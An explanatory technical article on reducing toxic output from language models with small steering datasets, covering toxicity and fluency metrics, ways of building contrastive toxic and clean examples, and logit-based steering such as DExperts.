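# Steering language models away from toxic text with small datasets

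## What is toxic output, and how are toxicity and fluency measured?

Toxic output is language model text that insults, threatens or demeans people. Researchers mostly take their definition from online comment moderation. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) call a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way "that would make someone want to leave a conversation". They admit that this judgment is subjective. They work at Jigsaw, the Google unit that produced much of the data and software used in this field.

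Detoxification methods are meant to make toxic output rarer without making the rest of the model's writing worse. Some need only a few dozen to a few hundred example texts, which are used to train a small component that steers the output of a much larger base model.

### How a model continues a prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the longer text. Repeating this twenty times produces a twenty-token continuation.

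Inside the model the text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, the token's activation at that layer, from the lists that the layer below produced. From the last activation of the latest token the model computes its logits, one raw score for each token that could come next. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

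P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials would be about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, would give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Always choosing the most likely token tends to make the text repetitive, so the program usually draws one at random according to the probabilities. Before the draw, top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and drops the rest. With p = 0.9, the first two tokens in the example are enough (0.91 before rounding), so top-p sampling drops the third and rescales the probabilities of the first two to 0.73 and 0.27.

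### Why a harmless prompt can end badly

The base model learned its probabilities from web pages, some of which are toxic. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, ran an automatic toxicity classifier over the roughly 8 million documents that OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. On a scale from 0 to 1, 4.3% of them scored 0.5 or more. At least 40,000 of the documents had circulated on a forum that Reddit has quarantined, and another 4,000 on one that it has banned. A model that predicts such text well has to give toxic tokens some probability, so random sampling will eventually pick one. More toxic tokens then tend to follow, because the model is now continuing text that includes the first one.

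A harmless-looking word can determine whether a continuation becomes toxic. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". If the next word is "her", the story is probably about an assault, whereas "his" may lead to the man reaching for his coat. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts from which all five of the unmodified models they tested produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were themselves toxic, but the harmless ones often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of".

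Any single continuation is unlikely to be toxic. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, sampled one continuation per prompt from the smallest GPT-2 and found that 4.2% scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, did much the same with four newer models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and their classifier flagged between 3.0% and 4.3% of continuations as toxic. The close match is partly luck, because the two studies used different classifiers and different samples of prompts, but models newer than GPT-2 clearly still produce some toxic text.

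### The data that most experiments share

The prompts in most of these experiments come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset published by Gehman and colleagues. They took sentences from a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, drawing 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale because a random sample would have contained few toxic ones. They split each sentence in half and used the first half, which averaged about 12 tokens, as the prompt. The classifier scored each half separately. Of the roughly 100,000 prompts, 22,000 are toxic and 77,000 are not.

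Half of the original sentences score above 0.5 for toxicity, but fewer than a quarter of the prompts cut from them do, so a "non-toxic" prompt is often the clean half of a toxic sentence. Results on these prompts probably overstate the risk from everyday text. Even so, some researchers now consider most of the prompts too mild. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) reports results only for a "challenging" subset of 1,199 prompts, on the grounds that base models already score low on the others.

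Researchers usually take examples of toxic and non-toxic writing from comments that Jigsaw has released. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists about 2 million from Civil Comments and about 160,000 from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Civil Comments was a commenting plugin, and the comments appeared on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that Jigsaw showed each of these comments to about ten people, and some to more than a hundred. The label is the share of raters who called the comment toxic, so seven out of ten gives 0.7.

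To split comments into toxic and non-toxic sets, Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, and as non-toxic only if none did. They left out the comments in between, which gave them about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments.

Neither source contains much implicit hate, which is hard to detect because it lacks the usual warning words and can even sound friendly. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) provides a dataset of it. They collected a toxic and a benign set of 20 to 50 example sentences for each of 13 minority groups, then had the language model GPT-3 write more like them. Half of the resulting 274,186 statements are toxic, and 98.2% contain no profanity or slur. Human raters judged 94.5% of the toxic examples in a checked sample to be hate speech. The benign statements matter because classifiers that rely on mentions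 of a minority also flag harmless text. The paper gives an example containing the words "racism is wrong" that fooled one classifier. ToxiGen serves both as a set of prompts and as a test of whether a method removes anything beyond swearing.

### What a toxicity classifier returns

Liu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, which gave 250,000 texts for most of the methods they compared. That is too many to rate by hand, so a classifier scores their toxicity. The classifier is a model trained on comments that people had rated, and it gives each text a number between 0 and 1.

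Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw, has been the standard choice for measuring toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls Detoxify the most used open alternative. Its makers trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Rodríguez and colleagues instead used a version of the text-reading model RoBERTa adapted to sort toxic from non-toxic sentences, and reported the percentage it flagged as toxic.

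All these scores are estimates. When Gehman and colleagues rated 100 web documents, their ratings correlated with Perspective's at 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On 100 continuations from GPT-2, the correlation was only 0.65. They also read the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic, and much less of ordinary text is toxic. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that set, the same score would mean only about a 9% chance in a collection where 4% of texts are toxic. A cutoff of 0.5 is therefore a convention for comparing methods and a weak basis for calling any particular sentence toxic. Classifiers also treat some groups of speakers unfairly and can change when their owners retrain them.

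Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old results with it.

### Two measures of toxicity

Gehman and colleagues introduced the pair of numbers that most later papers report. For each prompt they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, with p = 0.9, and scored every one. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts with at least one continuation at 0.5 or above. A toy case with three continuations per prompt:

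| Prompt | Scores | Highest | At least one at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.70 | yes |
| B | 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30 | no |
| C | 0.02, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.20 | no |

EMT is (0.70 + 0.30 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.40, and TP is 1/3. The average of all nine scores is only 0.19. Both measures use only the highest score for each prompt, which makes sense if one toxic output is enough to do harm.

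Both measures therefore also depend heavily on how many continuations are drawn. If each continuation has an independent 2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among 25 is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. Among 10 it is 18%. This can mislead readers of the older literature. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations for one of their methods, PPLM, because each took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2. They then listed its results beside others based on 25. The smaller sample would have given PPLM some of its apparent advantage even if the method had no effect.

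In that 2020 study, GPT-2 had an EMT of 0.51 and a TP of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic ones. The TP of 0.48 is reasonably consistent with the 4.2% toxicity rate that Surana and colleagues found for single continuations of the same model. If every prompt carried that 4.2% risk, TP over 25 continuations would be about 0.66. A lower value would be expected if the risk is concentrated in certain prompts, though the two studies also used different samples.

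Training newer models to follow instructions can make them less toxic. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) report that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a toxicity probability of 20% on non-toxic prompts and 99% on toxic ones. For the version Meta trained to follow instructions, the figures were 2.6% and 63%. The paper defines the measure loosely, as an average score, so the figures are useful for comparing the two versions but should not be compared with Gehman's. Detoxification papers mostly test base models, partly because these have more toxicity to remove.

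### Fluency, relevance and diversity

A model that produced only full stops would have a toxicity of zero. Papers therefore report what happened to the rest of the writing, and the commonest number is perplexity. It expresses how surprising a text is to a language model that scores it. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the scoring model gave to token i after seeing the tokens before it. Take three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and its inverse is 4. On average the scoring model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

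Perplexity can measure two different things. One is the fluency of the steered model's output, which a separate model scores. Liu and colleagues used a larger model, GPT-2 XL, as the scorer, and Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, used LLaMA2-7B. The other is how much steering has damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary prose. Rodríguez and colleagues had the steered model score 20,000 fixed sentences from Wikipedia, and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) also used Wikipedia text. Values from the two kinds of measurement, or from different scoring models, cannot be compared. Lower perplexity is usually taken to mean more fluent text, though dull and repetitive text can also score well.

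Relevance is how close a continuation stays to its prompt in meaning. Liu and colleagues showed raters 960 pairs of continuations from different methods, covering 120 prompts. Three raters judged each pair, choosing which continuation was less toxic, which was more fluent and which followed more naturally from the prompt. A cheaper method replaces the raters with a model that turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Relevance is then the cosine similarity of the prompt's and continuation's vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. With a prompt at (3, 4) and a continuation at (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A continuation at (4, −3) would get 0. The calculation is the same for real vectors, which have hundreds of entries.

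Diversity, or Dist-n, is the number of different n-word sequences in a prompt's continuations, divided by the total number of words. A low score means the model repeats itself. For example, the continuations "he went home early" and "he went home late" have eight words in total. Five of the words are different, so Dist-1 is 5/8 = 0.63. There are four different pairs of neighbouring words and three different triples, so Dist-2 is 0.5 and Dist-3 is 0.38. In tests by Liu and colleagues, unsteered GPT-2 scored 0.58, 0.85 and 0.85 on Dist-1 to Dist-3. The Dist-3 score is close to the maximum of 0.9 for a 20-word continuation, which contains only 18 triples. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still reports EMT, TP, perplexity and Dist-1 to Dist-3, with Detoxify as the classifier.

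### What small data competes with

The obvious way to make a model less toxic is to train it further on non-toxic text. Gehman and colleagues did this with GPT-2, and Liu and colleagues repeated it in 2021 on a larger version of the model. They scored all of a public recreation of GPT-2's training data with Perspective, kept the least toxic 2% and continued training on that. Even that 2% came to about 150,000 documents, or 63 million tokens. EMT on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.527 to 0.428 and TP from 0.520 to 0.360, while perplexity rose from 25.5 to 31.2.

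That is a modest improvement for so much text, since more than a third of the prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. The method also requires updating the whole model, which takes more computation as models grow. By contrast, Rodríguez and colleagues trained their steering component on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences.

A small component can act in four places:

- **Next-token probabilities.** Liu and colleagues train two small models, one on toxic and one on non-toxic comments, and use the difference between their logits to shift those of the base model before it picks a token.
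- **Finished text.** A second model takes the base model's complete answer and rewrites it.
- **Activations.** Rodríguez and colleagues rescale and shift the numbers that pass between layers, so that those from toxic sentences come to resemble those from non-toxic ones.
- **Weights.** Lu and colleagues change the model's own stored numbers with a short round of training on text that they generated for the purpose.

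## How is a small detoxification dataset built?

The toxic and non-toxic texts in a small detoxification dataset need to differ in toxicity and in as little else as possible. If twenty toxic comments are about football and twenty polite ones are about cooking, a component trained on them may steer the base model towards writing about cooking. Coincidental differences like this mostly cancel out across several hundred thousand comments but may not across a few dozen, so researchers either choose the texts carefully or write them for the purpose.

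### Sampling comments that people have labelled

The easiest source to use is a collection that people have already rated, such as Jigsaw's. A researcher draws some toxic comments and some non-toxic ones without trying to match them. The toxic set might include the mildly rude "Only a fool would paint a kitchen orange", and the non-toxic set might include "The bus was late again this morning". In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) took 10,000 Jigsaw comments of each kind and trained on 2,000 of each.

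The alternative is to use contrastive pairs, in which a toxic and a non-toxic text are alike in other respects. How much the pairing helps depends on what the steering component does with it. The simplest component is a steering vector, a fixed direction to add to the model's activations. If h(x) is the activation for text x, one way to compute the vector from n pairs is to average the differences:

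(1/n) Σᵢ [h(cleanᵢ) − h(toxicᵢ)] = mean of h(clean) − mean of h(toxic)

Changing which clean text is paired with which toxic one does not affect the right-hand side. Pairing helps here only because it makes both sets cover the same topics in the same style. Random sampling also does this, but slowly as the sets grow. The chance difference between the two averages shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of n, so going from 20 comments a side to 2,000 makes it ten times smaller.

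Some methods do need real pairs. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, look for single numbers inside the model that are consistently higher, or consistently lower, for the good half of a pair than for the bad half. For detoxification, they used highly toxic entries from RealToxicityPrompts as the bad halves and safe responses as the good ones. They also tested a general recipe for building pairs from existing texts, which matches a good text with the bad text closest to it in meaning by comparing vectors, as in the measure of relevance. It might match "Orange paint makes a small kitchen look smaller" with the comment about the fool. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, steering with these pairs gave a detoxification score of 89.99, against 89.24 for the original pairs, where higher is better. The difference is too small to favour either, which suggests that automatic matching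 is good enough for this method.

### Asking people to rewrite toxic sentences

Two versions of the same sentence make a closer match than two separate comments. "Only a fool would paint a kitchen orange" could become "I would not paint a kitchen orange". ParaDetox, which Logacheva and colleagues published in 2022, is a dataset of such pairs from crowd workers. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) extends its procedure to new languages and describes the three tasks involved:

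1. A worker rewrites the toxic sentence politely and keeps its main content, or skips it if no polite version is possible.
2. Workers check whether the two sentences mean the same.
3. Workers check whether the new sentence is still offensive.

*Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) adds that a rewrite should be as fluent as the original. A small team can do this work. Two annotators produced 1,103 German rewrites from a pool of 3,521 toxic sentences, and two others produced 1,007 Hindi rewrites from a pool of 2,328.

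Workers need to be able to skip messages because some consist only of an insult and have no polite version. The multilingual project therefore covers only vulgar or profane wording and leaves out deep insults and hatred of groups. Such pairs can teach a component to avoid swearing, but they contain little of the implicit hate that ToxiGen collects.

### Letting the base model write the toxic half

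Comments from a website may not resemble the toxic text that a particular base model produces. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, therefore took their toxic examples from the model they wanted to steer. For GPT-2 Large, a version with 774 million parameters, they built the pairs in four steps:

1. **Generate.** They sampled 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens without any prompt, scored them with Perspective and kept the 500 most toxic.
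2. **Rephrase.** GPT-4 rewrote each text respectfully and positively while keeping its meaning.
3. **Filter.** They kept the pairs whose two halves had similar likelihoods.
4. **Add cues.** They added a generic prompt to each half that marked it as toxic or non-toxic.

If GPT-2 had produced the line about the fool, GPT-4 might have returned "Orange is an unusual colour for a kitchen". The cues might be "The following text is rude" and "The following text is polite". Li and colleagues drew 20 of the finished pairs at random and computed a steering vector from the average difference in activations.

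Larger models rarely write toxic text unprompted, and 10,000 samples did not contain enough of it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the recipe for these models, using 1,000 toxic sentences from ParaDetox as prompts. The "self-generated" examples from these models thus depend partly on ParaDetox.

A text's likelihood is the probability that a model gives it, and for texts of equal length, a higher likelihood means a lower perplexity. The filter in step 3 is there because GPT-4 rewrites are usually tidy, while unprompted GPT-2 output often rambles. Without the filter, the non-toxic text in nearly every pair could also be the better-written one, and averaging would not remove such a consistent difference.

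Suppose an activation consisted of two numbers, one for toxicity and one for polish. If the toxic texts averaged (0.9, 0.2) and the rewrites (0.1, 0.8), the steering vector would be (−0.8, +0.6), and much of its effect would be on polish. If the researcher keeps only pairs in which both texts are about equally polished, the toxic text will be slightly more polished in some pairs and the rewrite in others, so these differences roughly cancel. The vector is then close to (−0.8, 0) and changes little except toxicity.

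The argument is sound, but likelihood, like perplexity, is only a rough measure of polish. Li and colleagues give no cutoff for "similar". They say the cues produced better vectors but give no numbers, and they did not run their method without the filter, so the benefit of both steps is unmeasured.

They did test the source of the pairs and the pairing itself, on 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts:

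| Pairs used for the vector | EMT | TP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated, parallel | 0.203 | 0.04 | 39.4 |
| Self-generated, not parallel | 0.216 | 0.07 | 41.6 |
| ParaDetox | 0.327 | 0.19 | 32.1 |

Using non-parallel examples instead of parallel pairs raised EMT by only 0.013. This increase is probably noise, because going from 20 pairs to 40 in the same test raised EMT by 0.026, and more data should not make the vector worse. The effect should also be small given how averages work.

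The gap between self-generated and ParaDetox pairs is much larger, but it overstates the difference in quality. The ParaDetox vector left the text more fluent, as one would expect if it steered more weakly. Li and colleagues also varied the steering strength, which sets how far the vector moves the activations. At a lower strength, the self-generated pairs gave the same perplexity as ParaDetox, 32.1, with an EMT of 0.270 and a TP of 0.11. In this fairer comparison, their advantage in EMT is 0.057, less than half of the 0.124 in the table.

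That is still a worthwhile gain from changing only the data. Its cause is less clear because ParaDetox differs from the model's own text in several ways. People wrote both halves of each pair, the sentences come from online comments, and the toxicity is mostly explicit.

### Replacing only the offending words

In *From Chaos to Cure* (2026), Shang, Cheng and colleagues find the toxic words in a prompt and replace only those, rather than rewriting the whole prompt, which can change much more than the toxicity. They call their method Model-Agnostic Adaptive Detoxification (MAAD) and the resulting examples an antidote dataset.

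To find the words they use RoBERTa, fine-tuned on Jigsaw data to score toxicity. For a span of text s the score is F(s) = σ(g(s)), where g(s) is the classifier's raw output and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A window slides over the prompt and picks out every span of one, two or three tokens. In a prompt of m tokens there are 3m − 3 of them. Each span then gets a gradient norm:

G(s) = ‖ ∂F(s) / ∂e(s) ‖₂

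Here e(s) is the span's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the classifier. The gradient measures how much the toxicity score would change if each of those numbers changed slightly, and the norm is the gradient's length. A large value means that the score is sensitive to this span. The method selects every span above the average for the sentence:

toxic spans = { s : G(s) > average of G over all spans }

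For simplicity, suppose the only spans in "Only a fool paints kitchens orange" are its single words. If their norms were 0.10, 0.05, 0.90, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, the average would be 0.22 and only "fool" would exceed it. Since the cutoff is an average, some span will nearly always exceed it, even in a harmless sentence. The paper's overview diagram shows a safe prompt going through unchanged, so a separate check presumably protects such prompts.

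The next step puts a blank in place of each selected span and has an instruction-following model such as ChatGPT fill it. "Only a beginner paints kitchens orange" would be one result. The edited prompt P̃ has to meet two conditions relative to the original prompt P:

F(P̃) ≤ λ and sim(P̃, P) ≥ δ

The function sim measures closeness in meaning. After trying several values, Shang and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and δ to 0.8. A much lower λ allows almost no toxicity, but the final output drifts from its prompt. A much higher λ lets toxic prompts into the data and makes the output far more toxic. A high δ keeps the text relevant but rules out edits that would remove the toxicity. A low δ allows freer editing but also weakens detoxification, which Shang and colleagues attribute to inaccurate location of the toxic words.

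Each finished record has four parts. An inoffensive one might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Only a fool paints |
| Continuation | kitchens orange, and you are one |
| Corrected prompt | Only a beginner paints |
| Corrected continuation | kitchens orange, because it is hard to cover later |

The base model writes the corrected continuation from the corrected prompt. Shang and colleagues describe no toxicity check on this continuation. They rely on a clean prompt leading to a clean continuation, which is supported by a comparison in which GPT-2 XL's continuations were less toxic after edited prompts than after the originals. A small correction model trains on these records and on others whose "corrected" half is a copy of the original, so that it learns to leave good text alone. The paper describes the amount of data as small but gives no number.

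To measure what locating and editing contribute, Shang and colleagues had ChatGPT do the same task without those steps. On 10,000 random prompts, GPT-2 XL's expected maximum toxicity (EMT) rose from 0.235 to 0.313 and its toxicity probability (TP) from 0.071 to 0.130, while relevance fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.507. On 5,000 toxic prompts, EMT rose from 0.354 to 0.432. EMT also rose by 0.070 to 0.076 for three other base models on the random prompts, but these results are not independent confirmations because the same correction model is designed to serve all the base models.

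Shang and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT does not identify toxic words precisely. But switching to plain ChatGPT apparently also removed the two conditions on toxicity and similarity, so weaker checking could explain the worse result just as well. The simpler data still achieved about three quarters of the full reduction from GPT-2 XL's unsteered expected maximum toxicity (EMT) of 0.563 on the random prompts.

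### Rewriting a whole corpus

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao and colleagues rewrite an entire collection of toxic text to produce a clean corpus that could replace the original in training. They tested a more modest version of this, rewriting a dataset of hateful statements about social groups and then fine-tuning several base models on 640 of the rewritten statements.

A language model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, rewrites each text in response to an instruction to remove the toxicity and keep the meaning. Beside it runs a smaller model that Shao and colleagues trained on the toxic corpus. Nothing marks the toxic spans in advance. At every token the procedure measures the distance d between the two models' probabilities and turns it into a suppression factor:

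α = ln(1 + d) / (1 + ln(1 + d))

The factor α is 0 when the models do not differ and approaches 1 as they diverge. It sets both how many tokens to suppress and how strongly. The procedure selects about αV tokens, where V is the vocabulary size, choosing those that the toxic model favours most relative to the rewriting model. It then subtracts α times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit from each selected token's logit. Even a slight difference between the models affects many tokens. With d = 0.01 and V = 100,000, α is just under 0.01 and the procedure suppresses nearly 1,000 tokens.

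The rewriting model produces three versions at each of six temperatures, a setting that makes its choice of tokens more or less adventurous. A ranking step scores all 18 as follows:

score = w(1 − toxicity) + (1 − w) · similarity to the original

With w = 0.5, a version with toxicity 0.10 and similarity 0.80 scores 0.85. A less toxic but less faithful version, with toxicity 0.02 and similarity 0.60, scores 0.79.

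After fine-tuning on these texts, GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability (TP) fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on ToxiGen prompts about the kinds of groups in the training data. It fell from 0.40 to 0.19 on prompts about disability, which Shao and colleagues had left out of that data. The model's writing also became much more repetitive (Dist-3 fell from 0.46 to 0.22), and its perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5.

Shao and colleagues also tested the procedure with parts removed. With one rewrite per text at a single temperature, the instruction alone lowered TP only to 0.48. Suppressing toxic tokens as well lowered it to 0.26. Picking the best of three rewrites made the texts slightly more faithful, raising average similarity from 0.847 to 0.869, but TP rose to 0.28. The full search over six temperatures produced the 0.18 figure, so having more versions to choose from also seems to help.

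Those results are for GPT-2 XL, and the evidence for the special suppression rule is weaker for other models. For LLaMA2-7B, texts made with an older, simpler way of contrasting two models gave a TP of 0.15, against 0.16 for the new rule, and a lower perplexity. For OPT-6.7B, the rewriting instruction without suppression reduced TP from 0.79 to 0.19, and the full procedure reduced it to 0.16. The new rule helped more on the disability prompts, where TP was 0.29 without suppression and 0.19 with the full procedure.

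A faithful rewrite also preserves prejudice, which is a more basic problem. In one of the paper's sample rewrites, the wording is polite but the narrator still feels uneasy whenever a Black man enters the shop. ParaDetox workers could have skipped such a text, whereas an automatic pipeline that rewards similarity to the original favors keeping it. When a text is hateful rather than just rude, it may be better to discard it than to rewrite it.

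### Weighting examples by their influence

Some labelled comments are better examples than others. A comment may be only borderline toxic, or mostly about something else. Dixon and colleagues keep every comment in their sample but give more weight to the most clearly toxic ones.

They begin by defining toxicity for the model with sets of three short texts: a neutral prompt x, a completion y₊ that contains the concept and a completion y₋ that fits equally well without it. The paper illustrates this with giraffes. Someone looks out of the window and sees an elegant tall "striding giraffe" or an elegant tall "soaring cloud". For toxicity, "My new neighbour is a" could continue with "fool" or "plumber". The language model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the sets and the researchers checked all 507 by hand. For each one they compute

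φ = (1/T₊) log p(y₊ | x) − (1/T₋) log p(y₋ | x)

where T₊ and T₋ are the lengths of the completions in tokens. The gradient of φ shows which small changes to the model's weights would make the toxic completion more likely relative to the neutral one. Scaling each gradient to length 1 and averaging them gives a direction q. The influence of a comment z is then

influence(z) = −qᵀ (G + cI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

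Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's prediction error on the comment, and training on that comment would move the weights in the direction −∇L(z). If this direction aligns with q, training on the comment would make the model more likely to produce toxic completions, and the score is high.

The matrix G measures curvature, meaning how strongly each change in the weights would alter the model's predictions on ordinary text. Dixon and colleagues estimated it from 100 extracts of Wikipedia articles. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to changes that would disturb the model's general behaviour. Adding cI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, ensures that the inverse exists.

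Dixon and colleagues compute a separate score for each layer, rescale the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and turn them into weights with a softmax. A temperature controls how unequal the weights are. At temperature 1, four comments with scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1 would get weights of about 0.44, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.06. The effective sample size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 2.5 instead of 4. In a check with 1,000 Jigsaw comments, the middle layers had an effective sample size between 10 and 100, so a large labelled set can work much like a small chosen one.

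They added the weights to two existing methods of steering activations, LinEAS and AcT. Rodríguez and colleagues had trained LinEAS on 32 sentences of each kind. AcT is an earlier method that fits each layer separately. They used a language model to measure what share of the output was toxic, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check the steered model's other abilities.

| Base model and method | Toxic output | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | MMLU |
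|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | 34.4% | 32.3 | 55.0% |
| LinEAS, equal weights | 9.5% | 32.4 | 52.0% |
| LinEAS, influence weights | 1.8% | 34.6 | 52.0% |
| AcT, equal weights | 8.3% | 32.4 | 52.4% |
| AcT, influence weights | 3.1% | 51.6 | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unsteered | 26.8% | 24.2 | 56.2% |
| LinEAS, equal weights | 10.1% | 25.5 | 55.4% |
| LinEAS, influence weights | 5.2% | 25.1 | 55.4% |
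| AcT, equal weights | 25.7% | 26.1 | 51.7% |
| AcT, influence weights | 17.7% | 34.7 | 27.6% |

With LinEAS, weighting cut toxic output by half or more and barely affected the model's other abilities. It seriously damaged those abilities with AcT, where Llama's MMLU score fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Weighting can evidently act like stronger steering, and Dixon and colleagues leave a comparison at equal perplexity to future work.

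LinEAS also reduced toxicity much less on RealToxicityPrompts. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.1% to 3.4% for Gemma and from 4.7% to 3.9% for Llama, differences that could be due to chance in a sample of about 1,000 prompts.

It is also unclear whether the curvature calculation is worth the extra computation. A score based only on how well a comment's activation lines up with the average toxic direction takes much less computation, but it ranked the comments quite differently (the rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order). Dixon and colleagues did not steer with weights from that score, so it might work just as well.

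### Which properties of examples matter

The experiments use different base models, prompts and classifiers, so their effects cannot be strictly ranked. The clearest results concern the content of the toxic and clean examples in each pair. Toxic examples work better when they resemble what the base model itself writes. Clean examples must actually be non-toxic, which simply asking for a polite rewrite does not guarantee, and they should stay close to the originals in meaning without being nearly identical.

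Exact one-to-one pairing matters less than its popularity suggests, at least for steering vectors based on averages. These vectors need two sets of text that cover the same topics in the same style. For someone with time to prepare fifty pairs, the best-supported method is to collect toxic output from the base model, have a stronger model make limited edits, and check every edit for toxicity and meaning. Matching the two halves of each pair for likelihood is sensible and takes little effort, but its effect is still untested.

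## How does a small component shift the next-word probabilities?

Steering at the output does not change the base model's weights. The base model computes its logits as usual, and a small component then raises some and lowers others before the next token is sampled.

### Two small models and their difference

DExperts, which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, is still the method that researchers compare new ones with. They fine-tuned one GPT-2 model on Jigsaw's non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on its toxic comments (the anti-expert). At each step the base model, the expert and the anti-expert all process the same text, and the program samples from

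softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the steering strength. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, so adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

new P(token) ∝ P(token) · (P⁺(token) / P⁻(token))^α

The sign ∝ means that the program still has to divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

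Take the earlier prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" and suppose that only three tokens could follow. With α = 2 and invented probabilities, the calculation is:

| Next token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | (Expert / anti-expert)² | Base × factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| his | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
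| a | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The most likely token has become the least likely. The other two keep their original ratio of 3 to 2. The expert gives "his" a much higher probability than "a", but the anti-expert has the same preference, and anything the two small models have in common cancels out. Both learned from online comments, so a general tendency to write like a commenter should have little effect on the output.

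With α = 2, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large using an expert and an anti-expert of the same size. EMT on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.527 to 0.314 and TP from 0.520 to 0.128, while perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4. Using a 124-million-parameter expert and anti-expert instead lowered EMT slightly further, to 0.302, but raised perplexity to 38.2. Sampling from the non-toxic expert alone, without the base model or anti-expert, gave an EMT of 0.485. Training on non-toxic text evidently reduces toxicity only a little by itself, and most of the reduction comes from contrasting the expert with the anti-expert.

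These experts were trained on about 1.6 million comments, though about 650 toxic comments were enough to train a weaker version. Training the small anti-expert took 18 minutes on one graphics processor, and the small expert, which had far more training text, took almost three hours.

Surana and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with GPT-2 Small as the base model, the original small experts and α = 1.5. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero. They had lowered α from 2 and added a penalty for repeated tokens because the steered text was repetitive. They did not report perplexity, so it is unknown how much the steering reduced fluency.

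### Steering without an expert

Liu and colleagues also tried using only the toxic anti-expert. They put the base model in the expert's place, so z⁺ = z and the formula becomes

softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

In the example above, the probability of "her" would fall to 0.31 instead of 0.03. On GPT-2 Large, this version reached an EMT of 0.352 and a TP of 0.191, still a large reduction in toxicity. But perplexity doubled to 52.0, and Dist-3 fell from 0.85 to 0.73, a sign of repetition.

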